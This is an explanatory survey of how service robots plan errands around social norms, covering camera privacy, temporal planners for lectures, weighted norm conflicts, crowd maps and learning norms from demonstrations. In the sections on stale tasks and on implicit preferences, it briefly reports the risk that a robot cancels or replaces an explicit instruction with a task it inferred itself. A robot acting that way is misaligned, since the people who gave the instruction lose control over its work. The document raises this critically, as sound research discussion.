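A human courier who enters Ms Okoro's empty office may also see the sick notes, but would have to stop to read them, would forget most of their contents, and could be embarrassed if she came back. A robot's camera can capture every legible page as it passes, and someone who has never been in the building can enlarge the picture months later. Letting a robot into a room may therefore let everyone with access to its recordings see what is there.

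People in the room can't easily tell who is watching or listening through a robot. The remote-controlled robot showed the driver's live face on its screen, on the principle that anyone who can see should also be visible, but colleagues often had to walk round to the front to find out who was driving. Lee and Takayama wanted a light or sound to identify the driver from every side, so that the robot wouldn't be an "anonymous lurker". Most errand robots have no driver's face to show. Snackbot's operator could see and hear employees through the robot. The employees wondered how much it did by itself, but none believed they were talking to the operator. They had agreed to be recorded, but the microphone could also pick up colleagues who stood around listening, whether or not those colleagues had joined the study.

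Pan and colleagues recommend that an office robot look attentive without seeming to fixate on employees. The participants they quote talk about monitoring rather than staring, but the robot's behavior could look like staring because it followed a person at a constant distance and kept them centered in its camera view unless another action was moving its base.

A robot could close a shutter over its colour camera at the door, where people can see it do so, and navigate the office using depth and laser sensors. Switching off both colour and depth would make it worse at driving. The robots in Ecuador and Cardiff tracked people with laser scanners but needed a camera that measures colour and depth to map desks and chairs. Depth alone is enough for that mapping, and a depth image doesn't show the writing on a sick note.

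Once the robot closes the shutter, it would lose clues to whether Ms Okoro is busy, since the classifier built by Banerjee and colleagues looks for things like faces, phones and laptops. The robot could collect those clues from the corridor first, but only by looking through her doorway before she has agreed to anything.

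## Planning errands around lectures and meetings

A robot that reaches lecture hall 2 at 10:24 can interrupt Dr Lind or wait in the corridor for 26 minutes. At 10:20 it had better options, such as asking whether the adapter was urgent or delivering a parcel somewhere else first. To choose one of those, the task planner has to reason about norms that apply only for a while.

### The sleeping roommate

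In *Too Cool for School* (2014), Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti built a planner of this kind with a children's hospital in mind. In their example, a robot has to tell a boy playing in his room that lessons have started, then escort him to the schoolroom. It normally speaks to him, but if his roommate is asleep, it should beep and show the message on its screen instead.

The planner stores each fact as a value with a time interval, so that (open, [2, 13]) means that a door is open from time 2 to time 13. It gets from John's sleep to the silent message in four steps:

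1. A sensor variable reports that the other child is sleeping.
2. A rule infers from this that the social context is "silent". The context ends when the sensor stops reporting a sleeping child.
3. Every way of addressing Tom has a list of required conditions. Speaking requires that there is no special context, and showing the message requires the silent one. The planner can therefore use only the screen.
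4. Interval constraints fix the order. The robot has to reach the bedroom before it addresses Tom.

The planner generates new goals by the same method. It infers from Tom's being in his bedroom that he is skipping school, and so adds the goal of fetching him.

Tomic and colleagues ran the planner on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory flat. The experimenter typed in the sensor values, an adult man played Tom, and the planner assumed that he agreed to come along. When the experimenter entered "none" for the roommate, the robot chose to speak, which it did by playing a recorded sound. When the experimenter entered "sleeping", it beeped and displayed the message. The trial shows that changing one fact can change the plan while the goal stays the same. It doesn't show that a robot could tell a sleeping child from one who is lying still, and results from interruptibility detectors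 suggest that this is hard.

Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that the norms in this planner are fixed, hard constraints. If the robot's screen broke while John was asleep, the planner would find no way to tell Tom about school.

### Twenty-four spare minutes

The adapter errand fits the same form. The timetable supplies the fact (lecture, [10:00, 10:50]) for hall 2, and a rule infers the context "lecture under way" from it. An ordinary handover at the lectern requires that this context is absent, so the remaining work is arithmetic on times.

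Let d be the robot's departure, a its arrival outside the hall, h the handover and E the end of the lecture, all in minutes after 10:20. The drive takes 4 minutes. Suppose that Dr Lind stays for 5 minutes after the lecture, and that the robot should be standing clear of the door 2 minutes before 200 people come out. Then

a − d = 4,  a ≤ E − 2,  E ≤ h ≤ E + 5

With E = 30, the robot has to leave by minute 24, which is 10:44, and arrive by minute 28. These limits form what computer scientists call a simple temporal problem, in which each limit applies to the difference between two times. The hospital planner solves such problems by working out what each limit implies for the others, and rejects a plan if two limits clash.

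The robot can use the 24 minutes to take Ms Okoro a parcel. It needs 5 minutes to get to the post room, 2 to load, 6 to reach her office, 3 to hand over the parcel and 5 to get to the hall. That makes 21 minutes, so it arrives at 10:41 with 7 minutes to spare. If the errand took 30 minutes, it would exceed the 28-minute limit, and the planner would have to put the parcel off until after the lecture.

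However, a simple temporal problem assumes that the planner can choose the length of every gap, when in fact Ms Okoro decides how long she stays on the phone. A consistent schedule shows only that both errands can fit, so the robot also needs a cut-off time. It reaches her office at 10:33 and must leave by 10:43, even if it still has the parcel.

| Option | Dr Lind gets the adapter | Main drawback |
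|---|---|---|
| Go at once and wait outside | 10:50 | The robot stands idle in a corridor for 26 minutes |
| Deliver the parcel first | 10:50 | The robot may miss Dr Lind if the lecture ends early |
| Enter silently | About 10:25 | Students still see a robot come in |
| Message Dr Lind and follow the answer | Depends on the answer | Dr Lind may not look at the message |

Whether the planner allows a silent entry depends on the wording of the rule. In the hospital, a rule against noise was enough because John had his eyes shut. Students in a lecture can see the robot come in, so the rule for hall 2 has to restrict entering as well as speaking.

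A message is a small interruption, although it could pop up on the projector if Dr Lind is using the same laptop for slides. That can't happen if the projector has no picture because an adapter is missing. The robot should send the message before it sets off for the post room. If Dr Lind replies at 10:30 that the lecture has stopped, a robot waiting outside could be at the lectern a minute later, while one on its way to Ms Okoro would need several minutes to get back. Asking the member of staff who is putting the adapter on the tray is even easier, since "Can this wait until 10:50?" takes a few seconds to answer.

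If the lecture cannot go on without the adapter, the planner needs no special override, provided that the context requires both a lecture in the timetable and a lecturer who is able to teach. Once Dr Lind reports that teaching has stopped, the context no longer applies and the robot can hand over the adapter in the ordinary way. The deadline also changes, so the robot should now leave at once and arrive at 10:24, saving the class up to 26 minutes.

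The rule should also apply until the lecture actually ends, even if it runs late. If Dr Lind is still speaking at 10:52, a robot that relies on the timetable will drive in during the last example. The hospital planner is a better model here, because its silent context lasted as long as the sensor reading did. The robot can use the timetable to decide when to set off, but it has to check at the door whether the lecture is over.

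### Manners added to a finished plan

A robot can also apply norms after the planner has produced a plan. In *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*, Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues gave an armless robot the errand of taking pages from a printer to a place behind a closed door. The basic plan had five steps: go to the printer, have a person load the paper, go to the door, have a person open it, and drive through.

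They wrote their norms as pairs of a condition and an action, such as "received help, thank" and "a person is blocking the way, ask to pass", without mentioning printers or doors. A separate list tied the conditions to the errand. For example, it stated that the robot has received help once somebody has loaded the paper. A program then went through the plan and inserted the social actions before, after or alongside the existing steps. Some insertions triggered more. To get help, the robot approached someone, and being close to a person meant it also had to greet them. The plan had 12 actions at first and 34 in the form that the robot executed.

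This separation lets a designer keep the norms when the errand changes, or switch off a norm without rewriting the plan. Carlucci and colleagues used different sets of norms in 70 runs with passers-by in their university department. In 42% of the runs the robot completed the errand with their help, and in another 42% nobody answered it. The team did not compare the sets of norms, so the results can't show whether saying "please" made a difference.

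The program inserts social norms only after the planner has chosen the robot's steps, which limits how well it can handle lectures. It can add an interruption that stops the robot while a corridor is crowded, and could presumably make it wait outside a hall in the same way. But it cannot send the robot on a parcel errand first, even if there is time, because that would require a different plan.

A language model can plan from norms stated in ordinary words, without formal rules. One household rule in *LUDIUS* forbids the robot to speak to anyone on a work call. When a resident asks it to find out whether such a person would like tea, it has to wait at the door until the call ends and then ask. Another rule bans loudspeakers after 10 p.m., so if a resident asks for the news at 11:10, the robot has to turn on the television with captions and no sound. Refusing the request counts as a failure,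 just like breaking the rule.

In the part of the benchmark about one family's customs at the Korean New Year, the best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, passed 87% of the scenes. The researchers also reversed the customs in 11 scenes, for example by having the robot serve children before their elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed the original scene, it also passed the reversed one. Current models can evidently plan by the rule they are given, even when it contradicts ordinary custom. But most scenes last only two to four simulated minutes, so they don't test whether a model can fit in a parcel errand before a lecture ends.

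All three of these systems start from ready-made rules, whereas *EvoPlan* (2026) derives its constraints from the logs of earlier robot runs.

### Maps of busy places and busy hours

No timetable lists the times when people crowd around the coffee machine, but a robot can learn them by watching. Tipaldi and Arras (2011), in *I want my coffee hot! Learning to find people under spatio-temporal constraints*, modelled people's activities with a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a rate that depends on the place and the time. If people turn up along a route at a rate of λ per minute and the robot spends T minutes there, it should expect λT encounters. The probability of at least one is

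P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Suppose the robot has watched the corridor to hall 2 for an hour while lectures were on, and counted 6 people. The simplest estimate of λ is 0.1 per minute. On a four-minute drive, the robot would then meet 0.4 people on average and have a 33% chance of meeting anyone. If the rate between lectures is 6 per minute, it would meet 24 people on average on the same drive. A six-minute route through the basement, at 0.5 per minute, would reduce that to 3. The detour therefore makes sense at 10:52, between lectures, but not at 10:30, when it would take two minutes longer and the robot would probably meet more people.

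A robot can use the same map to find people or to avoid them, and *Planning Problems for Social Robots* describes both uses. To find people, the planner looks for the path with the highest probability of meeting somebody, possibly before a deadline. A noisy vacuum cleaner that has to cover a whole flat can avoid people by learning not to clean the kitchen at lunchtime. *Please do not disturb! Minimum interference coverage for social robots*, by Tipaldi and Arras, proposed a planner for this kind of coverage.

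For the adapter errand, Dr Lind is easiest to catch at 10:50, but that is also when the corridor is fullest. The robot can avoid the crowd by driving at 10:40, while almost everyone is sitting down, and then waiting out of the way.

Tipaldi and Arras tested their way of finding people in a simulated office, whose staff followed routines from a questionnaire that 27 colleagues had answered over two weeks. The model of the staff's activity passed statistical checks there. It would probably work less well for a lecture theatre, because it is a Poisson process, which assumes that people turn up independently, and the people in a lecture all leave together. If lectures sometimes end at 10:45 and sometimes at 10:55, the map will show a moderately busy ten minutes, when the corridor is actually impassable for two minutes and nearly empty for most of the rest.

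A field test at a French university gives some idea of how useful such maps are. Vintr, Blaha and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Benchmarking of Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Maps of Pedestrian Flows*, sent a robot on ten two-minute patrols of an entrance hall in each of four 40-minute slots. In two slots, a learned map of pedestrian flows set the patrol times. In the other two, the robot patrolled at even intervals and relied on dodging people. Anyone who found the robot a nuisance could tear a tag off a sheet of paper.

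| Slot | Timing of patrols | People passing through in the slot | People present during a patrol | Tags torn off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20–10:00 | From the map | 115 | 17 | 0 |
| 10:00–10:40 | Evenly spread | 132 | 46 | 2 |
| 16:00–16:40 | From the map | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| 16:40–17:20 | Evenly spread | 23 | 14 | 1 |

With the map, the robot met about 15% of the people who came through in the morning slot, compared with 35% when it spread its patrols out. It had finished by 9:40, and roughly 70 of the 115 people came through in the last ten minutes. Vintr and colleagues write that they "proved" such a robot disturbs people less. The reduction in encounters is convincing, but three torn-off tags are very little evidence about annoyance, and each method had its own time slots. The robot could also do all ten patrols at the quietest time because they had no deadline and nobody was waiting for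 them, while most errands leave less choice about timing.

*Non-Parametric Modeling of Spatio-Temporal Human Activity Based on Mobile Robot Observations* (2022) tested a robot in simulations based on recordings of pedestrians. When the robot had to make every trip and could only change its route, using a learned map of human activity led to about 32% fewer encounters than always taking the shortest route. When it could skip some trips, it could also avoid peak hours. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) uses a map of how people usually move to predict their paths, and plans a robot's tour to account for crowds.

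A robot that learns from its own observations can miss a change in the schedule. Once it has learned to avoid the corridor at 10:50, it stops collecting evidence about that time. If the department then moves its lectures, the robot may go on avoiding an empty corridor for months. Occasional trips at times it has learned to avoid would correct this, but they would annoy a few people.

### What an interruption costs

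An errand can also leave the robot with no plan that keeps every norm. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a planner that lets the robot suspend norms. Each norm has a formula, such as "always: all rooms are clean", and a weight w. At every time step the robot keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one at step t adds γᵗw to the plan's penalty. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less. The planner picks the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

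One example is a simulated vacuum cleaner with four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not talking to people who are speaking (5), not getting damaged (200), and not letting anyone get hurt (40,000).

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. Waiting leaves the room dirty for those steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200, so the robot waits, much as it would outside a lecture.

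In another, there is broken glass on the floor while a person in the next room is on the phone. The robot has three options:

- It can ignore the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz put the chance that the person walks in during any one step at 0.125, so the first step alone costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001.
- It can vacuum up the glass and damage itself, which costs 200.
- It can go and warn the person, then leave the glass where it is. Getting there takes one step, and with a probability of 0.8 the call is still going on. The interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Never cleaning the room costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96.

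The robot therefore interrupts the call. Most people would agree with that choice, but it is sensitive to the settings. Almost all of the 103.96 comes from the dirty floor. If the weight for interrupting were 130 instead of 5, the total would be about 203, and the robot would damage itself to avoid disturbing a phone call. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 would have the same effect, because a floor that stays dirty forever would then add 200 to the total. So γ, which sets how much the future counts, looks purely technical but can determine whether the robot speaks. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

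A penalty for each time step does have an advantage over the flat penalty of 100 for entering the lecture, since a short intrusion adds fewer points than a long one. Suppose the penalty is 40 points per minute in the hall. Driving to the lectern and back takes two and a half minutes and still adds 100 points. Handing the adapter to an assistant in the back row takes half a minute and adds 20. With 4 points for the delay, the total is 24, which is lower than the 30 points for waiting until 10:50. But the assistant would probably keep the adapter until the lecture was over, so Dr Lind would get it no earlier and the robot would have disturbed the back row for nothing. The planner makes this mistake if it stops counting the delay when the adapter leaves the tray. It should count the delay until Dr Lind can use the adapter.

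The method also becomes slow as norms accumulate. Four norms, each of which the robot can keep or suspend, give 16 combinations at every step, and 20 norms give about a million. And the planner must know in advance how likely people are to move or hang up, which an office robot would have to guess.

The more basic objection is that somebody has to supply the weights, and Kasenberg and Scheutz don't say who. Frank and Riek (2019), in *Socially intelligent task and motion planning for human-robot interaction*, object to planners that rely on an expert's fixed weights. They argue that a norm's importance depends on the situation, and that the robot's own actions change the situation. For instance, a robot that sounds an alarm interrupts every conversation in the room, so staying quiet afterwards matters much less.

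The paper proposes a planner that accounts for how urgent its errand is and estimates how each possible action would change the social situation. The planner would then decide for itself when to breach an expectation. The planned test was a medicine delivery in a mock emergency department, including a case where asking for help would interrupt a clinician treating a patient. The paper reports no results.

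Even if it worked, somebody would still have to tell the robot how urgent the errand was. The requester knows most about this but also gains most from exaggerating. A building could limit exaggeration by setting the urgency of common errands itself, with emergency equipment at the top and coffee near the bottom, and by limiting each requester to a few urgent errands a month. For the adapter, the robot could also ask Dr Lind, who knows whether the lecture has stopped and would be the one disturbed by an unnecessary interruption.

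### The freshly mopped corridor

This planning depends on the robot having the relevant facts. In *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, a retrospective on a three-year project that built software for social robots, Khalastchi (2026) recalls a robot that didn't know a cleaner had just mopped an office corridor. Somebody had asked for coffee, and the robot took that corridor and left tracks all the way along it, which annoyed the cleaner.

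The robot had no detector for wet floors, so better rules or weights would not have helped. A cleaning rota might have listed the corridor for that morning, but not which stretch was still wet. An activity map could even have made things worse, because people tend to keep off wet floors and a robot looking for the emptiest route might have chosen this one. The norm protects work that somebody has just finished, and that person may already have left the corridor.

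Khalastchi and his colleagues considered asking a vision-language model whether the planned route was appropriate at that moment, but they never built this. The check could also have caught other things that no timetable lists, such as a group posing for a photograph. It would have to happen at the corridor entrance, because at 10:20 the robot may be on another floor. Khalastchi notes that the answer also depends on the errand. If mopping again would take the cleaner ten minutes and a detour would take the robot two, the robot should take the detour when it is carrying coffee, but it should probably go straight through when it is carrying emergency equipment.

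A fact can also change after the robot has made its plan. One of the project's robots, Alice, had instructions to tell a host when a visitor arrived. It drove up and announced the visitor about ninety seconds after he came in, while the two men were talking. The software had detected the arrival correctly, but it had no record of why the host wanted to know, so it could not detect that he already knew.

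A polite robot's errand is more likely to become pointless before it is finished than a rude robot's, because waiting for a lecture to end adds 26 minutes. Khalastchi recommends storing each task's purpose separately from its plan, along with the events that would complete or cancel the task. His team's software sometimes dropped old tasks after a while, which risks losing one that still matters.

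Suppose a student lends Dr Lind an adapter at 10:30, and the robot bringing one finds out while it is outside the hall. The robot should not abandon the errand without asking. Khalastchi argues that a guess about someone's purpose does not entitle a robot to cancel an explicit instruction. The member of staff who sent the robot may want its adapter to stay in the hall for the next lecturer, so the robot can message them to ask.

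## Learning norms from recorded behaviour

With most planners, somebody has to write down each norm and often give it a numerical weight. A robot could instead learn norms from demonstrations, which are recordings of acceptable behaviour, such as a person steering a robot considerately through a crowd.

A learning program can use such recordings to copy the driver's actions, infer a reward that would explain them, or extract explicit constraints the driver seems to have followed.

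### Copying the driver

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) published 8.7 hours of demonstrations in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, used a joystick to steer two robots, the four-legged Spot and the small wheeled Jackal, around the University of Texas at Austin campus. They made 138 runs, about 40 kilometres in all, on pavements, roads and lawns and inside buildings. They chose busy hours, and on two match days they drove near the football stadium. SCAND stores the sensor readings together with the joystick commands, so it shows what the driver did in each situation.

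Some older collections are larger. The two CoBots recorded 131 kilometres in 260 hours, but they drove themselves, so their logs record how their software behaved rather than how a considerate person would steer. For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023), Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues put sensors on 13 people, who walked about 100 kilometres in 20 hours. This captures ordinary manners without a robot, but a walker can let somebody past by turning sideways, which a robot with a tray can't do.

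The simplest way to copy a driver is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the driver's command from the sensor readings. Training reduces the total error

L = Σₜ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, aₜ is the driver's command and π is the policy. Karnan and colleagues gave their network two seconds of sensor readings plus the route and speed that a standard planner proposed. It learned to predict the driver's next 20 commands and the path over the next ten metres. They scored each predicted path by the furthest that it and the driver's real path strayed from each other. On runs that the network had not seen, the average was 0.26, compared with 1.25 for the standard planner.

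Fourteen people then stood in Spot's way or walked towards it indoors. On a five-point scale, they rated the trained policy 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for safety, and the standard planner 2.86 and 2.89. The standard planner is not designed to be considerate, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

The drivers decided what counted as considerate, and they did not interact with the people they passed. They walked about two metres behind the robot, where passers-by could see that somebody was in charge. Karnan and colleagues warn that the recordings may carry regional habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left.

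Even these few drivers had different styles. From ten seconds of data, a classifier could tell two of them apart on the same route in 74.48% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one acceptable way to drive through a scene. This is a problem for behaviour cloning. If half the drivers pass a standing person 0.6 metres to the left and the other half pass 0.6 metres to the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which would take the robot into the person.

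*SoGuDiff* (2026) avoids the averaging by keeping several good paths for each training scene. However, a planner generated these paths from costs that the researchers wrote for norms such as passing on a preferred side. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, also used artificial examples. They point out that most research on social navigation concerns people's movements, while a norm such as not cutting a queue depends on what people are doing. Their program drew 500,000 maps of people queuing or chatting and marked the areas a robot should avoid. The network handled 95.75% of the test maps with queues, some of them 15 people long, although it had trained on queues of at most five.

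A generator like this could also produce scenes of lectures in which the hall is off limits. But the researchers have to know the norm before they can draw it, so the network learns to recognise situations but does not discover what people expect in them.

### Inferring the reward behind a route

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good, including the recorded behaviour.

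Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy in 2008. They assume that people choose better routes more often, but not always. The probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ))/Z, with R(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + w₂f₂(ξ) + …

Each feature f measures a property of the route, such as length, and the feature's weight w sets how much it adds to the reward R. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program chooses the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. "Maximum entropy" means that the model matches the average features of the recorded routes and otherwise leaves the choice as random as possible.

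Suppose a robot can reach lecture hall 2 by a direct route of 40 metres or a detour of 55. In 100 recorded trips through an empty building, drivers took the direct route 82 times. With only two routes, the odds depend on the difference in reward. If each metre reduces the reward by a, then 82/18 = exp(15a), which gives a ≈ 0.1.

In another 100 trips, two people stood talking in the corridor, and the direct route passed between them. Drivers now took it only 20 times. If passing between the two people costs b, the direct route has a reward of −4 − b and the detour has −5.5, so

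80/20 = exp(b − 1.5)

and b ≈ 2.9. The drivers behaved as if walking between two people in conversation were about as bad as 29 extra metres.

With thousands of possible routes, the program has to find the weights by adjusting them gradually. It compares how often a feature occurs in the recordings with how often the current weights predict it. If b starts at 0, the model predicts that 82% of the trips will pass between the talkers, but only 20% of the recorded trips did, so the program raises b until the two figures agree.

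A penalty like this is more useful than a copied command because it applies to other buildings. If the only detour adds 10 metres, the robot should take it, but if it adds 60 metres, the robot should go between the talkers, perhaps after asking.

*Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning spares designers from making assumptions about the reward but requires them to make assumptions about the features. If the drivers always stayed out of hall 2 during lectures, but the features covered only distances, speeds and the number of people nearby, the program could only infer that the drivers were avoiding crowded rooms. The robot would then not deliver anything to the canteen at lunchtime.

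Neural networks can reduce the need for hand-designed features. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to produce a map of rewards from people's paths and the shape of the space. From a few demonstrations, their simulated robot learned to yield to a person at a narrow crossing and to avoid deadlocks. But the network's inputs still included nothing about what people were doing other than where they walked.

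### Counting where people walk

A robot can work out the costs for some norms by counting. Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, used this method to teach Vulcan, a robotic wheelchair, where to drive in a corridor. Vulcan tracked pedestrians with lasers while it explored buildings at the University of Michigan. The software recorded each person's position across the corridor, from 0 at the wall on their left to 1 at the wall on their right. It sorted the positions into equal bins and divided the count in each bin by the total. The planner then added a higher cost wherever people seldom walked.

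Separate counts covered places where people crossed from one area into another and situations where other people were in the corridor. None of the counts referred to a particular corridor, so Vulcan could use them in a building it had never visited.

Johnson and Kuipers drove the wheelchair Vulcan around a loop for about 90 minutes each with the original and new planners, among people who didn't know about the experiment. Its average position in corridors moved from 0.48, almost exactly the middle, to 0.66. It passed oncoming pedestrians on the usual side for the US in 59.5% of 42 encounters with the original planner and 88.5% of 61 with the new one. The passing distance stayed at about half a metre.

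Pedestrians also moved further to their right, from an average of 0.55 to 0.62, a shift of 15 to 20 centimetres. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people found the robot easier to predict and so followed the norm more closely. A simpler explanation is that a wheelchair keeping to its own right leaves more free space on an oncoming pedestrian's right. In either case, a robot that kept counting after joining the traffic would partly be measuring its own influence on pedestrians.

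Counting how often people do something also can't show whether they do it because of a norm. People may keep left because lockers line the right-hand wall, even though nobody expects them to. This hardly matters in a corridor, since the robot does well to drive where people are used to traffic.

### Constraints from good behaviour alone

A person can check an explicit constraint more easily than the weights of a neural network. *EvoPlan* extracts constraints from robot logs and writes them in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements that change over time. The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some moment". So

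□(clearance ≥ 0.48 m)

is true of a run if nothing ever came within 0.48 metres of the robot. The margin by which a run satisfies a formula is its robustness, ρ. For this formula, ρ is the run's smallest clearance minus 0.48. A run with a smallest clearance of 0.70 metres has a robustness of 0.22, and one with 0.40 metres has −0.08.

Learning norms from the logs is difficult because they contain only acceptable behaviour. The formula □(clearance ≥ 0 m) is true of every recorded run, but it is also true of a robot that brushes past everyone it meets. A simple method that set the limits from percentiles of the data was too strict and rejected every demonstration.

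*EvoPlan* gets its bad examples by distorting the good ones. Ten programmed distortions do things like speeding a run up or crowding the space in front of the robot, and a language model adds one more distortion for each clip. A distortion specifies only which direction is worse, such as faster or closer, and not where the limit lies. A language model then proposes and edits formulas, and the program scores them by

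(average ρ on real runs) − λ₁ · (average of max(0, ρ) on distorted runs) − λ₂ · (complexity)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two deductions. A formula scores well if real runs satisfy it comfortably, distorted runs don't, and it is short.

Applied to SCAND, this search produced 17 clauses, all of which hold "at every moment". Besides the clearance of 0.48 metres, the robot must keep at least 0.6 metres away unless three or more people are around, and must never be less than 0.42 seconds from hitting a pedestrian. These are the limits of what the drivers tolerated rather than distances that people enjoy, and 0.48 metres is barely outside Hall's intimate zone. Some clauses hardly restrict the robot, such as the speed limit of 2.6 metres per second, since SCAND's drivers went no faster than 2.0.

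The limits seem to come from the data, since varying the size of the distortions by a factor of 16 moved the limits by a median of only 0.6%. The choice of distortions matters much more. Without the distortions that concerned crowd density, the formulas kept only 4% of the improvement in detection that those distortions had brought. Without those that concerned clearance, they kept 53%, because the demonstrations already contained much of the information. The method is therefore weak at detecting violations that the distortions don't imitate.

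The researchers used the constraints as a filter on two navigation policies trained without them. One was a widely used pretrained policy, and the other was a small network trained to copy it. Before each move, the filter predicted the next five steps. If those steps broke the formula and something was within a metre, the filter replaced the move with the one with the highest robustness. Each policy made 1,839 runs in simulated buildings, with and without the filter.

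| | Pretrained policy | Small copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that stopping would have avoided | 241 → 44 (down 82%) | 209 → 14 (down 93%) |
| Contacts with people crossing from the side or behind | 455 → 297 (down 35%) | 344 → 81 (down 76%) |
| Runs that reached the goal without hitting a person | 58.7% → 57.6% | 32.1% → 32.7% |

In the last row, far fewer runs ended in a collision, but no more of them succeeded, so most of the runs that no longer hit someone must have failed in some other way. Stopping short is much better than hitting someone, but the robot still fails to deliver the adapter. The share of runs that neither hit a person nor reached the goal rose from about 3% to 24% for the pretrained policy and from 38% to 62% for the small copy.

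The constraints also detected contacts poorly. They flagged only about half of the 1,696 contacts that occurred in the simulator (a recall of 0.518) and raised false alarms in 22% of 2,599 stretches without any contact. The same search without distorted examples had a recall of 0.477, so adding them helped only slightly. With them, the final formula also accepted only 78% of the demonstrations, compared with 98% without them. The filter presumably still prevented so many contacts because it checked every move several steps ahead and had everyone's exact position.

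The team also ran a Jackal robot in a real office, where a simpler monitor, rather than the learned formula, triggered new plans whenever someone came within one metre. In one run, a person stepped into the robot's path and ended up about 2.5 centimetres from it, without contact. The office runs show that the robot can react and replan, but not how the learned constraints would work among real people.

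Real examples of bad behaviour would be better than distorted ones. *NavWareSet* (2026) contains recordings of considerate and inconsiderate driving by two robots in seven indoor set-ups. The researchers staged these scenes under controlled conditions, so they could record inconsiderate driving without annoying anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

### Evidence in the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn some of what people want without any recordings, from the state of the room it enters. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the fact that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives and have left it more or less as they want it. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking near the vase and it is still intact,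 so she probably cares about it.

Their algorithm considers different rewards that Alice might have been pursuing. For each reward θ, it works out the probability that she would have left the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm picks the θ that maximizes this probability and adds the resulting reward to the reward for the robot's own task.

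Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flimsy leaflet stand is still upright in the corridor outside hall 2 after 20 people have walked past it. If people don't care about the stand, each has a 10% chance of knocking it over, and the stand survives all 20 with a probability of 12%. If they do care, each has a 1% chance of knocking it over, and the stand survives with a probability of 82%. A robot that started undecided should now be about 87% sure that people care. After two passers-by, it should be only about 55% sure.

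Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase and a toy train that would break if stepped on. In another world, the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the other battery, even though its instructions didn't mention the train. Methods that penalize every change to the room failed this test.

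The algorithm also failed in one world, where the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. A later version, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), behaves the same way. Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, because the robot has to know how the world works and which features might matter. They also warn that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given, and suggest it could ask Alice when the two conflict.

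In an office, this kind of inference would work best for objects. Cables taped to the floor and papers in neat piles suggest that somebody wants them to stay that way. However, a fire door wedged open with a chair suggests the same thing, so the robot would still need to get the safety rule from elsewhere. The robot can also learn little about interruptions this way, because they leave hardly any trace, and hall 2 looks the same at noon whether or not a robot drove up to the lectern at 10:24.

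### The lecture that nobody drove into

SCAND labels its runs with 12 kinds of social situation. The robot passes people in conversation in 38 runs, goes through a narrow doorway in 15 and crosses a queue in 6, but no label covers lectures or meetings. The doorway label means that the robot waited for a person to open the door, and doesn't cover the driver's decision about whether to go in.

Recordings of people driving robots or walking around show distances and speeds many times a second, but a decision not to enter a room leaves almost nothing to record. A driver who passes hall 2 during a lecture may be trying not to interrupt or may have no errand there. A driver who stops outside for 26 minutes will probably switch the recorder off, and if it stays on, the log will show that the robot was parked but not why.

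Signal temporal logic could easily express the norm, for example as □(lecture on → robot outside hall 2). *EvoPlan*'s grammar has a term for being inside an area but no signal for a lecture, and none of the distortions that the paper names sends the robot into a room at the wrong time.

Recording more driving would mainly help robots learn norms that are visible in movement. *SocialNav* (2025), which combined large-scale imitation with reinforcement learning, scored more than twice as high on social compliance as CityWalker, an earlier system. Compliance in that comparison meant keeping to places such as pavements.

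To learn when to wait outside a lecture, a robot would need logs of errands that record the instruction, the courier's options, what was happening in the room, and what the courier did. The logs also have to show the same errand under different conditions. If couriers wait outside in 38 of 40 deliveries during lectures and walk straight in for 38 of 40 between lectures, the lecture might explain the difference, but so might the closed door or the full hall. The logs therefore need to include lectures with the door open, and full halls before the lecturer has begun. They also need to include a few lectures that have stalled because an adapter is missing, where the courier walks in to deliver it. Otherwise, the robot will learn never to enter during a lecture.

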